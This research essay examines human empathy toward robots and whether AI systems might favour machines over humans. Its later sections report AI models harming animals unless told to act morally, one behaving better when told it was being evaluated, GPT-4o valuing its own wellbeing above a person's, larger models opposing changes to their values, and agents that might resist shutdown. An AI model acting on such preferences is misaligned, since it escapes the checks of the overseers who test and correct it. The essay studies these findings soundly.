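These answers aren't contradictory if the feeling and the belief come from different processes. Under the perception-action model, viewers can mirror the buckling of a robot's leg before they consider whether the robot can feel. Knowing the answer may not stop the reaction, just as someone who has measured two equal lines in an optical illusion still sees one as longer.

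Humanlike cues can therefore produce affective empathy for a robot even in people who don't believe it is sentient. Wincing when a robot is struck is poor evidence that a person believes it suffers, and people who rate machines low on the capacity for pleasure and pain may still feel discomfort when they watch one being beaten.

However, not everyone who disliked the videos was empathizing with the robot. Many viewers directed their disapproval at the people kicking it. One asked, "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?" Viewers can dislike the kicking because of what it reveals about the person doing it, or object to the waste of expensive equipment, without feeling any pain on the robot's behalf. Anger, the main emotion in both papers, fits these reactions at least as well as it fits empathy. Showing the same robot knocked over by a falling branch would help separate empathy from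 these other reactions, because there would be nobody to blame.

Yang and colleagues also asked viewers how they would react if someone did the same thing to an animal. In their written answers, most of those who had seen the spider robot distinguished sharply between the two, saying that an animal is alive and feels pain and that hurting one would be cruel. Viewers of the walking robots were more divided. One compared the robot to a mistreated pet, and among those who put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity, about 40 per cent supported some kind of legal protection. Others wanted protection only if robots became sentient or joined households as family members. Nearly all the spider robot viewers quoted in the paper thought property law was enough.

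If robots don't feel, it isn't obvious that people should empathize with them. Daryl Cameron, the engineer Alan Wagner and others treat this as an open question in *Empathy for and From Embodied Robots*, a review published in December 2025 in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*. They begin with hitchBOT, a cute hitchhiking robot whose destruction shocked people around the world. They ask what the ethical and practical consequences of such empathy are, and whether interacting with robots could strengthen people's empathy for one another. Some viewers of the abuse videos worried instead that people who are cruel to robots will become crueler to animals and humans. The experiments described here measured reactions to a single video, so they can't show whether either effect occurs.

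### The uncanny valley

In 1970, the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as they become more humanlike, until the robots look almost human and seem eerie. Liking then drops sharply before rising again for a perfect likeness. Mori called this dip the uncanny valley. One common explanation is that a humanlike face leads people to expect human movement, and they become uneasy when the movement is mechanical.

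If the uncanny valley affects empathy as well as liking, adding humanlike cues to a robot could eventually make people care less about it. Yang and colleagues instead conclude that uncanniness increases the urge to protect a robot. In their study, viewers rated the two-legged robot highest for eeriness and for giving them a tingling feeling, yet they felt as much anger on its behalf as on the humanoid's.

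The experiment suggests that people can find a robot creepy and still object to its mistreatment, but it isn't good evidence of an uncanny valley. The valley should appear just short of full human likeness, and nobody would mistake the two-legged robot or the humanoid for a person. Viewers rated the two-legged robot between the other two for humanness, though not significantly differently from the humanoid. They found it significantly eerier than the spider, but not significantly eerier than the humanoid. They also rated the robots after watching the abuse, so some of the unpleasant feeling may have come from the scene. Even without these problems, three robots would be too few to trace a curve.

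Researchers still disagree about the uncanny valley. Yang and colleagues cite meta-analyses suggesting that people respond badly to particular mismatches in a robot's features, but don't consistently like robots less at a certain level of human likeness. Personality and religious beliefs affect how eerie people find a robot, and the eeriness tends to fade as they see more of it.

Participants rated Sophia and Jennie above every other AI system on moral standing, with no obvious penalty for looking lifelike. Ladak and colleagues suggest that Jennie may be lifelike enough to have passed beyond the uncanny valley, which can apply to artificial animals too. However, participants saw only still pictures, which would make any mismatch between appearance and movement much harder to notice.

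Eeriness and moral concern may also have a common cause. Gray and Wegner proposed in 2012 that humanlike machines are unnerving partly because they seem able to feel. People also tend to give greater moral standing to things they believe can feel, so making a robot seem more sentient could make people both more uneasy around it and less willing to harm it.

### In the room or on a screen

Most of these studies used written descriptions, photographs or videos. A robot in the same room takes up space, can turn toward a person and can be touched, so it might provoke stronger feelings. In 2015, Seo and colleagues compared a physical robot with a simulated one on a screen and found that people empathized more with the physical robot. This fits the 26-entity study, in which participants gave AI systems with bodies high moral standing. But those participants saw only pictures, so physical presence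 can't explain their judgments.

Physical contact may also make mistreatment seem worse. In *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives*, ratings of how badly a device was mistreated averaged 4.3 when the interaction was both physical and spoken, and 3.8 when it was only spoken. The difference needn't depend on being in the room, since most people would consider hitting a person worse than insulting them, even on film.

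Films match the way people have mostly encountered robot abuse so far. In the representative AIMS sample from late 2024, Pauketat and colleagues found that 13 per cent had seen it in a gif or other visual media and only 4 per cent in person. Reactions could become stronger as more people encounter robots at home and at work. But people might also get used to seeing robots fall over, and researchers can't measure that with a single video or photograph.

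## Extending the animal pattern to robots

Many people feel anger or guilt when they watch someone kick a walking robot. Yet an argument based on the animal studies seems to imply that they should feel almost nothing:

1. Human care for other beings falls as their evolutionary distance from humans grows.
2. Robots are further from humans than any organism is.
3. The decline continues beyond the organisms that researchers have tested.
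4. Humans would therefore care very little about robots.

The argument is a reconstruction, since Miralles and colleagues don't discuss robots, and it concerns only human care for robots. Kate Darling, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab who reasons from animals to robots, comes close to the opposite conclusion. In *How we treat animals will inform our future with robots*, Selinger describes Darling's view that people easily become attached to robots with humanlike, animal-like or merely lifelike features, and Darling's proposal to give robots some legal protection. Darling's comparison doesn't depend on kinship. Philosophers such as Kant opposed cruelty to animals because they thought it made people crueller to one another, and Darling extends this reasoning to machines. Darling writes in *The New Breed*, as quoted in Times Higher Education's review, that "even if they themselves can't feel,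 we might feel for them."

### From organisms to machines

The premise that care falls with evolutionary distance is well supported for organisms. Felt understanding declined with distance in European adults, French children and autistic adults. Adults' willingness to save a species also declined, though less steeply. The argument doesn't require an explanation for these declines. If biologists discovered a new kind of worm, its divergence time from humans would be a sensible basis for guessing how people would respond to it.

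That guess would be sensible because worms inherit their bodies, so a distant relative usually looks unlike us. But designers decide what a robot looks like, and they can give it a face. Similarly, sweeter fruit generally contains more sugar, so someone who had only ever tasted fruit might wrongly expect a sugar-free diet drink not to taste sweet.

The premise therefore tells us about robots only if people respond to kinship itself, or to something else that every robot lacks.

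### A distance with no value

Robots and humans have no common ancestor from which they split, so their divergence time is undefined rather than very large.

People don't treat all machines and natural objects alike. In the 26-entity study by Ladak and colleagues, participants gave the robotic puppy Jennie more moral standing than the Roomba, and the river more than any of the AI systems. Calling the evolutionary distance between humans and machines infinite can't explain these differences, because all machines, rocks and rivers would then be equally distant from us.

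A defender could rank things without measuring the distance, counting anything that shares an ancestor with us as closer than anything that doesn't. Distance could also mean how little biology two things share. A rosebush has cells, DNA and a metabolism, as we do, and a robot has none of these. Both versions place robots farther from us than plants.

Some evidence fits this order. Ladak and colleagues cite a study by Pauketat and Anthis in which people placed "artificial intelligence" and "robots" at the edge of their moral circle, further out than apple trees. But people also placed AI and robots further out than murderers. Murderers are as closely related to us as anyone else, so people must have been considering something besides kinship.

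People also do not seem to base their empathy on how much biology they share with an organism. Jellyfish have nerves and muscles, so they share much more with us than rosebushes do, but people in the photograph test showed hardly more empathy for them.

### Three ways to continue the curve

Suppose we nevertheless give robots a divergence time greater than that of plants. What the animal data then predict depends on which curve we extend. The coefficients that Miralles and colleagues published for empathy give

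score = 0.91 − 0.0012 × *t* + 0.00000053 × *t*²

where *t* is divergence time in millions of years. The 0.91 is the highest score of any species, used here in place of the fitted starting value.

Without the last term, the formula is a straight line that keeps falling at the rate found closest to humans. It reaches zero at 0.91 / 0.0012, or about 760 million years. With the last term, the score falls until 0.0012 / (2 × 0.00000053), or about 1,130 million years, and then rises. The third option, the broken line, stops falling at 611 million years.

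| Shape | Jellyfish (824 million years) | Plants (1,496 million) | Something at 2,264 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −0.08 | −0.89 | −1.81 |
| Quadratic curve | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| Broken line | Lowest level | Lowest level | Lowest level |

The straight line can't be extended to robots, because it already predicts that people would choose jellyfish a negative number of times. The quadratic curve's predictions become too high at large distances. It gives something at 2,264 million years the same score as an orangutan, and it predicts that people would choose something at 3,000 million years in 208 per cent of its pairings. A quadratic curve always turns somewhere, and at most five species, a mushroom and four plants, lie beyond this curve's turning point.

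Rounding in the published coefficients makes little difference. The line could reach zero between about 730 and 790 million years, and the curve could turn upward between about 1,070 and 1,190 million. The three models differ in the same way for compassion. A straight line starting at the highest compassion score, 0.79, reaches zero at about 1,010 million years, the quadratic curve turns upward at 1,000 million, and the broken line levels off at 565 million.

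Only the broken line gives possible scores at every distance. It gives a robot the same score as plants and fungi, so it predicts that people would feel they understand robots about as little as they understand mushrooms.

The logistic regression would suit the argument better, because its predictions never level off and never become impossible. It would predict that people choose almost any organism over a distant enough robot. But with the unit inferred earlier for its coefficient, it also predicts that people would choose a jellyfish over a rosebush about 85 per cent of the time. Jellyfish and plants had similar scores, so the regression is already wrong for organisms much closer to us than such a robot would be.

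The defender's best option may be to argue that robots differ from organisms because they aren't alive, instead of extrapolating from the decline in empathy among organisms. If the lowest level of empathy reflects the recognition that something is alive, as Miralles and colleagues suggest, robots could fall below mushrooms. The photographs included no robots, rocks or other non-living things, so we can't tell from the study whether such a drop exists. The gradual decline among organisms wouldn't support this argument either.

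### Predictions for four kinds of machine

If people respond to humanlike cues rather than evolutionary distance, no single prediction covers all robots. The table compares this explanation's predictions for the photograph test with results from the 26-entity study and the 2023 AIMS survey of American opinion. The survey figures are average moral concern on a scale from 1 to 5, as reported by Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024).

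| Machine | Humanlike cues | Predicted place in the photograph test | Moral standing in the 26-entity study | Concern in the AIMS survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | Face, hands, upright body | Near the apes, unless it looks eerie | Sophia: among the top two AI systems | 3.34 (humanlike companion robots) |
| Robot dog with a face | Eyes, muzzle, four legs | Near other mammals | Jennie: highest of the AI systems | 3.10 (animal-like companion robots) |
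| Industrial arm | One jointed limb, no head | Near the scallop | Not tested | 2.78 (machine-like factory robots) |
| Program without a body | Nothing visible | At the bottom | ChatGPT: below Sophia, Jennie and Spot | 2.90 (complex language algorithms) |

Humanlike cues predict the order fairly well. The humanoid and the dog come first in both sets of results, and the arm and the program come well behind. Evolutionary distance predicts no differences here.

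The program's place is the hardest to predict, because it has no face but may converse at length. Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, compared the effects of looks and behaviour. They showed 1,163 Americans 13 pairs of imaginary artificial beings each and asked which being in each pair would be more morally wrong to harm. The researchers varied 11 features at random, so they could estimate how much each one changed the chance that a being was chosen.

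| Feature | Compared with | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Robot-like body | No body | +6.6 |
| Humanlike body | No body | +15.9 |
| Uses human language to a great extent | Not at all | +11.3 |
| Tries to avoid damage to a great extent | Not at all | +12.2 |
| Expresses emotions to a great extent | Not at all | +22.1 |
| Acts on moral judgments to a great extent | Not at all | +23.7 |
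| Works for a business | Social companion | −9.9 |

A program that expresses emotions could therefore make up for having no body. The last row also suggests that people may care less about factory robots partly because of the work the robots do. A fair test of how the industrial arm's shape affects empathy would compare the arm with a humanoid doing the same work.

What a program says can also affect whether people think it is conscious. Chiarella and colleagues cite a study in which most American participants attributed at least some conscious experience to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Another study found that people attributed more experience to a system that used emotional language, talked about its past or admitted it might be wrong. In the 26-entity study, however, ChatGPT scored about the same as a rock for pleasure and pain. These results may be compatible, since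 someone can suspect that a chatbot has some experience without thinking it can feel pain.

Appearance doesn't fully explain empathy toward robots with bodies, either. *Why Care About Robots?* (Coeckelbergh, 2018) describes an experiment by Darling in which people watched small toy robots called hexbugs and were then asked to smash them. They hesitated more when the experimenters had introduced the robot with a name or a lifelike backstory. The robots were the same in both cases, so neither distance nor appearance can explain the difference.

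Humanlike cues also don't easily explain why all the machines were rated so low. Every AI system scored lower than the ant on moral standing, even Sophia, which has a face and hands. If only humanlike cues mattered, Sophia should have scored higher than the ant, whose face is hard to see. People seem to mark machines down for being machines, perhaps because they believe machines can't feel. However, the study asked about moral standing, not how well people feel they understand each entity, and they might well say they understand Sophia's expression better than an ant's.

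### A ranking is not an amount

Even a robot with the lowest score in the photograph test might matter a good deal to people. To see why, suppose that people care about each being by some amount *w*, and that the chance of choosing being A over being B is

*w*(A) / (*w*(A) + *w*(B))

If a person's care is 9 for a gorilla and 1 for a robot, that person chooses the gorilla 90 per cent of the time. The same is true if it is 900 for the gorilla and 100 for the robot. The second person cares a hundred times as much about the robot, but the two people's choices do not show the difference. A score of zero would mean only that nobody ever chose the robot, since a person who always saves the gorilla may still be upset about the robot.

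Adding robots to the test would also change the animals' scores. If four robots joined the 52 species, every pairing was equally likely, and the robots always lost to organisms, a species that had scored 0.12 would rise to about 0.18, even though people cared no more about it than before.

A commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum makes a similar criticism of the original study and suggests asking instead how many animals of one species are worth one animal of another, or how much people would pay to save each species. These questions would also work for robots if participants knew that insurance would cover the owner's loss. Otherwise, they might pay to save a robot only because it is expensive.

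### What might matter on reflection

A defender can accept that looks drive people's first reactions and still argue that other things matter on reflection. Every organism in the photographs, from the gorilla to the rosebush, has a metabolism, can be injured and will die. A humanoid only looks as if it shares these traits. People might therefore sympathize with a convincing humanoid at first, then stop when they consider what it is. They could still care about an oak after the same reflection, because that concern never depended on a face.

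Chiarella and colleagues cite research suggesting that people spontaneously attribute mental states to animals they interact with, but often withdraw them when they reflect. The same could easily happen with machines. Reflection would then lower people's estimates of both animal and machine minds, so the gap between them might not grow. In *Psychological Perspectives Relevant to Artificial Sentience*, Pauketat (2021) describes a bias called substratism, in which people value artificial beings less because they are made of materials such as silicon. Someone with this bias would value a humanoid less even if it could suffer, so a loss of sympathy on reflection wouldn't prove that the reflection was sound.

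It is also unclear why metabolism should matter. One possible reason is that feelings help keep a living body within the limits it needs to survive, a process called homeostasis. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) points out that a Roomba already does something similar when it returns to its charging station. The authors ask what distinguishes a robot with a low battery from one that feels bad about it. They suggest that in humans, part of the answer may be the insula, a brain region that seems to interpret the body's states as good or bad. A defender who accepts this account would have to explain why no machine could interpret its own states this way.

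People who reflect on shared biology may also reach different conclusions about simple animals. According to *Digital minds in 2025*, the philosopher Ned Block argues that views that allow AI systems to be conscious conflict with views that allow simple animals to be. Someone who thinks feeling depends on living tissue has a reason to take jellyfish more seriously than robots, while someone who thinks it depends on sophisticated information processing has a reason to do the opposite. Reflection could therefore lead people to rank a humanoid higher or lower, depending on what they believe about consciousness.

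Vulnerability doesn't clearly separate organisms from machines, because robots can break down. In *Robot Vulnerability and the Elicitation of User Empathy*, Frederiksen, Fischer and Matarić (2024) ran an online experiment in which 220 people saw a robot that kept getting worse at a shopping task while telling a funny, sad or neutral story. The sad story made people more willing to help it. A robot can therefore seem vulnerable without a metabolism, though the defender could reply that this, too, is a first reaction that might fade.

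Reflection may change which feelings people are willing to act on more than it changes the feelings themselves. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, some viewers called their sympathy for the spider robot irrational but felt it anyway.

Coeckelbergh raises a deeper objection to setting looks aside. Philosophers usually decide whether something has moral standing by checking whether it has the properties they think matter, such as consciousness. Coeckelbergh argues that this approach demands more certainty than we have, noting that people once denied moral standing to slaves and animals, and that it ignores how we meet other beings, through their appearance, our relationships with them and the way we talk about them. On this view, a robot's looks are part of how it comes to have moral standing, and people who set them aside aren't necessarily seeing more clearly. The argument is about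 how people should think, so it doesn't predict what they would do after reflecting on a humanoid.

### Robots among the 52 species

The most direct test would add robots to the photograph study. Four would be enough to start with: a humanoid, a dog with a face, a headless four-legged robot and an industrial arm. Adding a few ordinary objects, such as a rock and a plate, would show whether people place all non-living things below the mushroom or only some of them. With as many participants as in the original empathy test, each of the four robots would appear in about 890 pairs, enough to estimate its score to within about 3 percentage points.

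This version would show where robots rank but not why. In a second version, researchers could show participants pictures of an invented animal with fur and large eyes. They would tell some participants that it was a newly discovered mammal, others that it came from another planet and had evolved separately from life on Earth, and the rest that it was a robot. The alien is a useful comparison because it shares no ancestor with us, like the robot, but is alive and can die. People seem able to make moral judgments about such beings. Ladak, Harris and Anthis cite a study by Sytsma and Machery in which participants thought it more wrong to harm more intelligent extraterrestrials.

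| If people respond only to | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Kinship | The mammal scores higher than the alien and the robot, which tie |
| Life and death | The mammal and the alien tie, and the robot scores lower |
| Appearance | All three tie |

Participants might assume that the alien feels pain and the robot doesn't, so the researchers would have to describe all three as equally able to feel. In the question about saving a life, they would also need to replace "in danger of death", which makes little sense for a robot, with "about to be destroyed permanently", which would fit all three. The researchers could tell some participants that the robot has a complete backup. If that made them much less willing to save it, the permanence of death would matter to them more than what the robot was made of.

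A test of the defender's reply would have half of the participants answer within a few seconds, and the other half first read how each being works and write down what they think matters about it. The defender expects the second group to favor the humanoid less, relative to animals such as jellyfish, than the first group does. The questions about understanding should go to different participants than the questions about saving, since people might still feel that they understand the humanoid's face after deciding to save the jellyfish.

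A study using photographs can't include the program without a body, because its picture would show only a screen. Giving it a voice while the animals stayed silent would bias the comparison in its favor. Written descriptions like those Ladak, Harris and Anthis used would suit it better, with ancestry, metabolism and the possibility of repair added to the list of features. Researchers could then compare the effects of a common ancestor and a humanlike body on the same percentage-point scale.

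## Whether robots would care about humans by the same rule

The decline in empathy with evolutionary distance can also suggest a worry about AI safety. If humans care little about beings unlike themselves, robots might care little about humans for the same reason.

This worry assumes that robots would share the human bias toward similar beings. The photograph studies recorded only human choices, so they can't support that assumption. Evolutionary distance is the same in both directions, but the response to it depends on the observer. People avoid ticks, for example, while ticks seek people out.

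Even close relatedness doesn't determine how an observer responds. The autistic adults in the study by Miralles, Grandgeorge and Raymond are at no evolutionary distance from other humans, yet they felt they understood most other mammals better than other people.

The premise also does not specify what counts as similar. A humanoid robot is shaped like a person but made of the same materials as a factory arm. If robots favoured bodies shaped like their own, a humanoid might care more about people than about factory arms. If they favoured metal and silicon, robots of any shape would care more about other machines than about humans.

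### Sharing another's state

Some researchers think a robot must be able to come to harm before it can care about anyone. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argue that work on artificial empathy has focused on cognitive empathy and on performing suitable responses, and has overlooked affect. They believe this approach encourages sociopathic behaviour, and that AI must be artificially vulnerable and fully empathic to keep people safe. Antonio Damasio, a neuroscientist in the group, says in Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* that an empathic AI must behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

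Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, tested a simple version of this in simulation. One agent had food, which it could eat or pass to a partner that had none. Each agent's energy was either high or low, and the trial ended if either agent stayed low for 10 steps. During training, the agent with food earned rewards for reducing its "drive", a measure of how far its body was from a healthy state. In some versions, its drive also included its partner's:

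drive = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive

Agents with only their own drive rarely shared, even when they could see that their partner was low on energy. Agents with the combined drive kept both agents alive. Those that couldn't see their partner's energy passed food very often, while those that could were more selective and passed it when the partner needed it. Only agents with the combined drive helped in two larger simulations, where agents moved around to collect food.

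The two agents had the same kind of energy needs, but that similarity wasn't enough to make them share. They shared because Yoshida and Man had added the partner's drive to the formula. A designer could in principle give the same weight to a human's condition, whatever the robot's body was like. But the simulated agents had direct access to each other's energy levels, whereas a robot would have to infer a person's condition from what it observed.

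A similar body could help with that. *Evolving robot empathy towards humans with motor disabilities through artificial pain generation* describes a robot meant to assist people with shoulder injuries. The robot maps a person's shoulder movement onto its own arm and uses the result to generate a synthetic pain signal. A robot without an arm would need another method. Designers can also draw looser comparisons between bodies. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* likens a low battery to hunger and overheated motors to feeling too hot. The added premise is most plausible for robots that match human bodies to their own in these ways, since they might respond better to people whose bodies and injuries correspond to something in their own.

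### From mortality to care

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, try to derive care from the conditions of having a body. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. An agent with a body is part of its environment, so events there can damage its sensors, its limbs and whatever selects its actions. This makes it vulnerable.
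2. Some damage is permanent, and an agent that does nothing will drift toward a state it can never leave. This makes it mortal.
3. To survive for long in an unpredictable world, the agent must keep many options open, which means maintaining its "empowerment".
4. Other agents can open up or close off its options, and cooperation often opens more than conflict does.
5. The agent therefore has a reason to protect others' ability to act, and it may come to treat reliable partners as part of itself.

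Empowerment is the influence an agent's actions have over future states of its environment. Researchers usually define it as the maximum information, in bits, that an agent's choice of actions can carry about what happens next. If every action has a predictable result, this simplifies to

empowerment = log₂(number of different states the agent can reach)

A robot that can reach eight states within a given time has 3 bits of empowerment. If damage leaves it with only four, it has 2 bits. A robot that has broken down completely stays in one state whatever it tries, so it has log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If a person opens a door that gives the undamaged robot eight more reachable states, its empowerment rises to 4 bits.

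The person's body makes no difference to this calculation. Christov-Moore and colleagues base the expansion of an agent's self on coordination, reliability and shared prospects of survival, although they write at one point that the self can expand to include "similarly embodied agents". A hospital robot and the technician who maintains it could have all three. The derivation seems to require interdependence and some shared exposure to harm, but not similar bodies. Similar bodies might still help indirectly. The researchers compare the expansion of the self to the way social animals quickly identify with others that mimic them or move in time with them, and a robot with legs can more easily walk in time with a person.

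The derivation is also limited to mortal agents, meaning those that can't recover through an outside reset, so it may not cover a robot with a complete backup.

If a robot cares about a person because the two depend on each other, its care may also end when that dependence ends. If the robot learns to open the door itself, the person no longer adds to its empowerment. A person who can switch the robot off could reduce its empowerment to zero. Christov-Moore and colleagues want robots that can be trusted with work such as looking after the elderly, but a bedridden patient can do little to increase a robot's empowerment. They answer that restricting others for short-term gain often backfires over long periods, and that partners can become part of the agent's self rather than just being useful to it. Neither answer guarantees that a robot would care for someone who can offer nothing in return.

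They acknowledge that an agent motivated to survive might resist being shut down, but think a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* raises the concern that a robot able to feel pain might try to eliminate the sources of its pain, possibly including humans.

There is little experimental evidence that care emerges in this way. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite the food-sharing result, but in that simulation the researchers had built concern for the partner into the agent's drive. In a better example, a simulated agent sought the widest possible variety of future actions and states. It gave up some of its own freedom to let a pet move more, although it had no explicit goal of helping. However, this happened when the researchers included the pet's states in the agent's representation, so the pet's freedom may have counted as part of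 the variety the agent was seeking.

### Breeding and training

Robots might not favour whatever resembles them, as humans tend to. People may respond to humanlike animals partly because evolution favoured parents who responded to their own young, and robots have no such history. Developers also choose what they train a system to value, and could train a robot to put people ahead of anything that resembles the robot.

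Domestication shows that human selection can matter more than relatedness. Sheepdogs are more closely related to sheep than to people, because our lineage split from theirs before dogs and sheep diverged. Yet they herd sheep for the shepherd. Breeders favoured dogs that worked well with people, much as training strengthens the behaviour that developers reward.

But breeders started with a social mammal that already formed bonds and cared for its young, whereas developers of language models start with human writing and the biases in it. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2024), Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, which had not been further trained to follow instructions, produced sentences that favoured the speaker's own group and disparaged outsiders. Some models with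 further training did too.

This supports the added premise by showing that a machine can acquire group favouritism without evolving it. But "we" in human writing usually means a group of people, so a model that has learned this favouritism won't necessarily count other machines as its own group. Models also don't copy every human bias. People tend to avoid expressing empathy for strangers, but *In praise of empathic AI* reports that ChatGPT didn't in tests published in 2024. A model that expresses empathy may not help, however.

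Trained values may also be less stable than bred ones. A gentle dog usually stays gentle when its owner phrases a command differently, but a language model's behaviour can change with one line of instructions. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) had nine models direct simulated tractors harvesting corn. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without using extra fuel or go around it, which usually took a little more. The tractors had plenty of fuel, and the models almost always avoided rocks, which damaged the tractor, so they were evidently able to use the controls.

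In one version, the instructions said that the drivers' score would depend partly on whether they behaved as moral agents, but didn't mention animals. The table shows how often five of the models drove over an animal with and without this instruction.

| Model | With the moral instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
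| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The moral instruction was easy to weaken. Adding four lines about how the tractor worked raised the rate from about 4 to 39 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from about 3 to 18 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. In separate runs, telling Sonnet 5 that it was in an evaluation cut its rate from 19 to 10 per cent, and telling it that its treatment of animals counted toward the score cut the rate below 1 per cent. Developers who test a model may therefore see better behaviour than it will show elsewhere, whereas a breeder can watch a dog for years in ordinary life.

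### How language models rank animals

Language models favour some animals over others, and their preferences look much like those of the people who wrote their training text. A preference for bodies like their own would not obviously explain this, since language models have no bodies.

Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, gave 17 models 1,003 statements that treat animals as things to use, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. On average, the models classified 86 per cent of the statements as speciesist (discriminating by species) but only 34 per cent as morally wrong. They judged statements wrong more often when the animals were used for fur (49 per cent) than for meat (28), and far more often when the animals were rabbits (69) than sheep (27). Rabbits and sheep are about equally distant from humans, so evolutionary distance can't explain that gap. In a separate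 test, four models refused 95 per cent of requests to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating cats, dogs and dolphins, but usually complied when the animals were pigs, cows and chickens.

These habits probably come from Western customs, and they can change quickly. Nautilus' *AI's Innate Bias Against Animals* (2025) reports that in 2023, GPT-4 usually did not mention the animals' suffering when asked about someone who poisons a neighbour's farm animals. By November 2025, ChatGPT mentioned the suffering even when the victims were fish, but it would still give recipes for any meat except cat and dog.

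In the sinking-boat dilemmas, seven models preferred humans to dogs and pigs more strongly than American adults did, and nearly always saved one human rather than 100 animals. But when Jotautaitė and colleagues described a human and a chimpanzee as having equal mental abilities and an equal capacity to suffer, none of the seven showed a preference. When the chimpanzee had greater mental abilities than the human, five models chose the chimpanzee and two stayed neutral.

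The models may therefore have been ranking individuals by mental ability rather than by species or body. This rule favors people over dogs, but a model that saves the cleverer chimpanzee might also save an AI system over a person it considers less clever. Jotautaitė and colleagues didn't test this, and they caution that mentioning mental abilities in the question may have led the models to give those abilities more weight.

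### Human lives and AI lives

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues compared humans and AI systems directly in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They gave models many choices between two outcomes and worked out how much value each model seemed to place on each outcome. For a number *N* of some good, such as lives saved in a particular country, they fitted the curve

value = *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*

and calculated how much of one good was worth as much as a given amount of another. By this measure, GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some humans.

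Part of this result fits the added premise, but similar bodies can't explain all of it. GPT-4o also traded roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life, though both groups have the same kind of body. The size of such ratios depends heavily on the fitted curves. If two curves have the same slope *a*, the exchange rate is *e* raised to the power (difference in *b*)/*a*. With the same difference in *b*, halving the slope would change a rate of 10 to 1 into 100 to 1. The direction of a preference is therefore more reliable than its exact size.

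Mazeika and colleagues also looked for something like favouritism toward kin. For each outcome in which an AI system replicates, they multiplied the copies' similarity to the original by how much the outcome helped the copies reproduce. This score resembles the *r* × *b* in Hamilton's rule for kin selection. The models' preferences matched the scores moderately well, but a model that favoured replication regardless of similarity would show some of the same pattern. The researchers were also mainly concerned with similarity in traits such as values, so their result provides little evidence about the effect of similar bodies.

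They also found that larger models were more opposed to future changes to their values. This doesn't mean the models resist retraining. The researchers retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly and report that this reduced its political bias. Developers who know about such preferences can therefore adjust them, at least in part.

### Models that prefer machine-written text

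Language models tend to choose text written by language models over text written by people, which is another possible sign of favouritism. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had five models choose between two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. The models chose product descriptions written by GPT-4 77 to 95 per cent of the time, while human judges chose them 36 per cent of the time.

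In *AI-AI Bias*, a 2024 preprint, Laurito, Davis and colleagues warn that AI assistants might implicitly discriminate against people who write without AI. But models may also prefer machine-written text because it is better written. Human research assistants chose GPT-4's paper abstracts 60 per cent of the time, so the models' preference for those abstracts isn't clearly a bias.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used the same data to test whether each model especially favoured its own writing. After adjusting for how much the models generally liked each writer's text, and how much each model liked machine-written text in general, the advantage for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points (95 per cent interval −0.8 to 4.6). The true advantage could be zero, and the analysis would probably have detected one of 5 points. The models seem to have shared a taste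 for a certain style without favouring their own writing.

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) seems to contradict this. It found that models preferred résumés they had generated to those written by people or by other models, even when content quality was the same. Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025) quotes the study's figures for this bias, which range from 68 to 88 per cent. These figures seem to come from comparisons with human-written résumés, where a general preference for machine-written text would have much the same effect as a model's preference for its own. But the models also preferred their own résumés to other models', which suggests that self-preference may depend on the task. Żatuchin also cites research in which models gave higher ratings to text they found predictable, whoever had written it, so familiarity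 may explain some of what looks like self-preference.

### From choosing text to moving a body

Preferences about text are weak evidence of how a robot would act. A model that picks a machine-written product description hasn't chosen between a machine's welfare and a person's, and the same model might stop for a pedestrian every time if it controlled a robot. Asking a model whose life matters more is also limited evidence, because its answer has no consequences.

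Tests that let models act can give different results from tests that ask for opinions. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) points out that earlier animal welfare benchmarks didn't measure whether models act on their answers when they have tools. Its own test lets models book trips for travellers. Among four models that took both this test and the tractor test, Brazilek and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash was best at avoiding harm to animals when booking trips but worst when driving.

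The tractor test also reversed the pattern in the sentences about killing animals, where models had protected cats, dogs and dolphins more than farm animals. All nine models ran over wild animals more often than farm animals, and boars more often than pigs. Bodily similarity probably doesn't explain this, because pigs are domesticated wild boar and have much the same body. Brazilek and colleagues suspect that the models were partly protecting the farmer's property. However, the two tests used different animals, and both were conducted only in text.

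None of these experiments changed the body of the system making the choice, so none tested the bodily version of the added premise. Researchers could test it by having the same model control a humanoid, a wheeled robot and a tractor in a realistic simulation. On each route it would meet a person, a humanoid robot or a wheeled robot, and avoiding a collision would set it back slightly. Researchers would leave morality and scoring out of the instructions and make all three obstacles equally easy to see and avoid.

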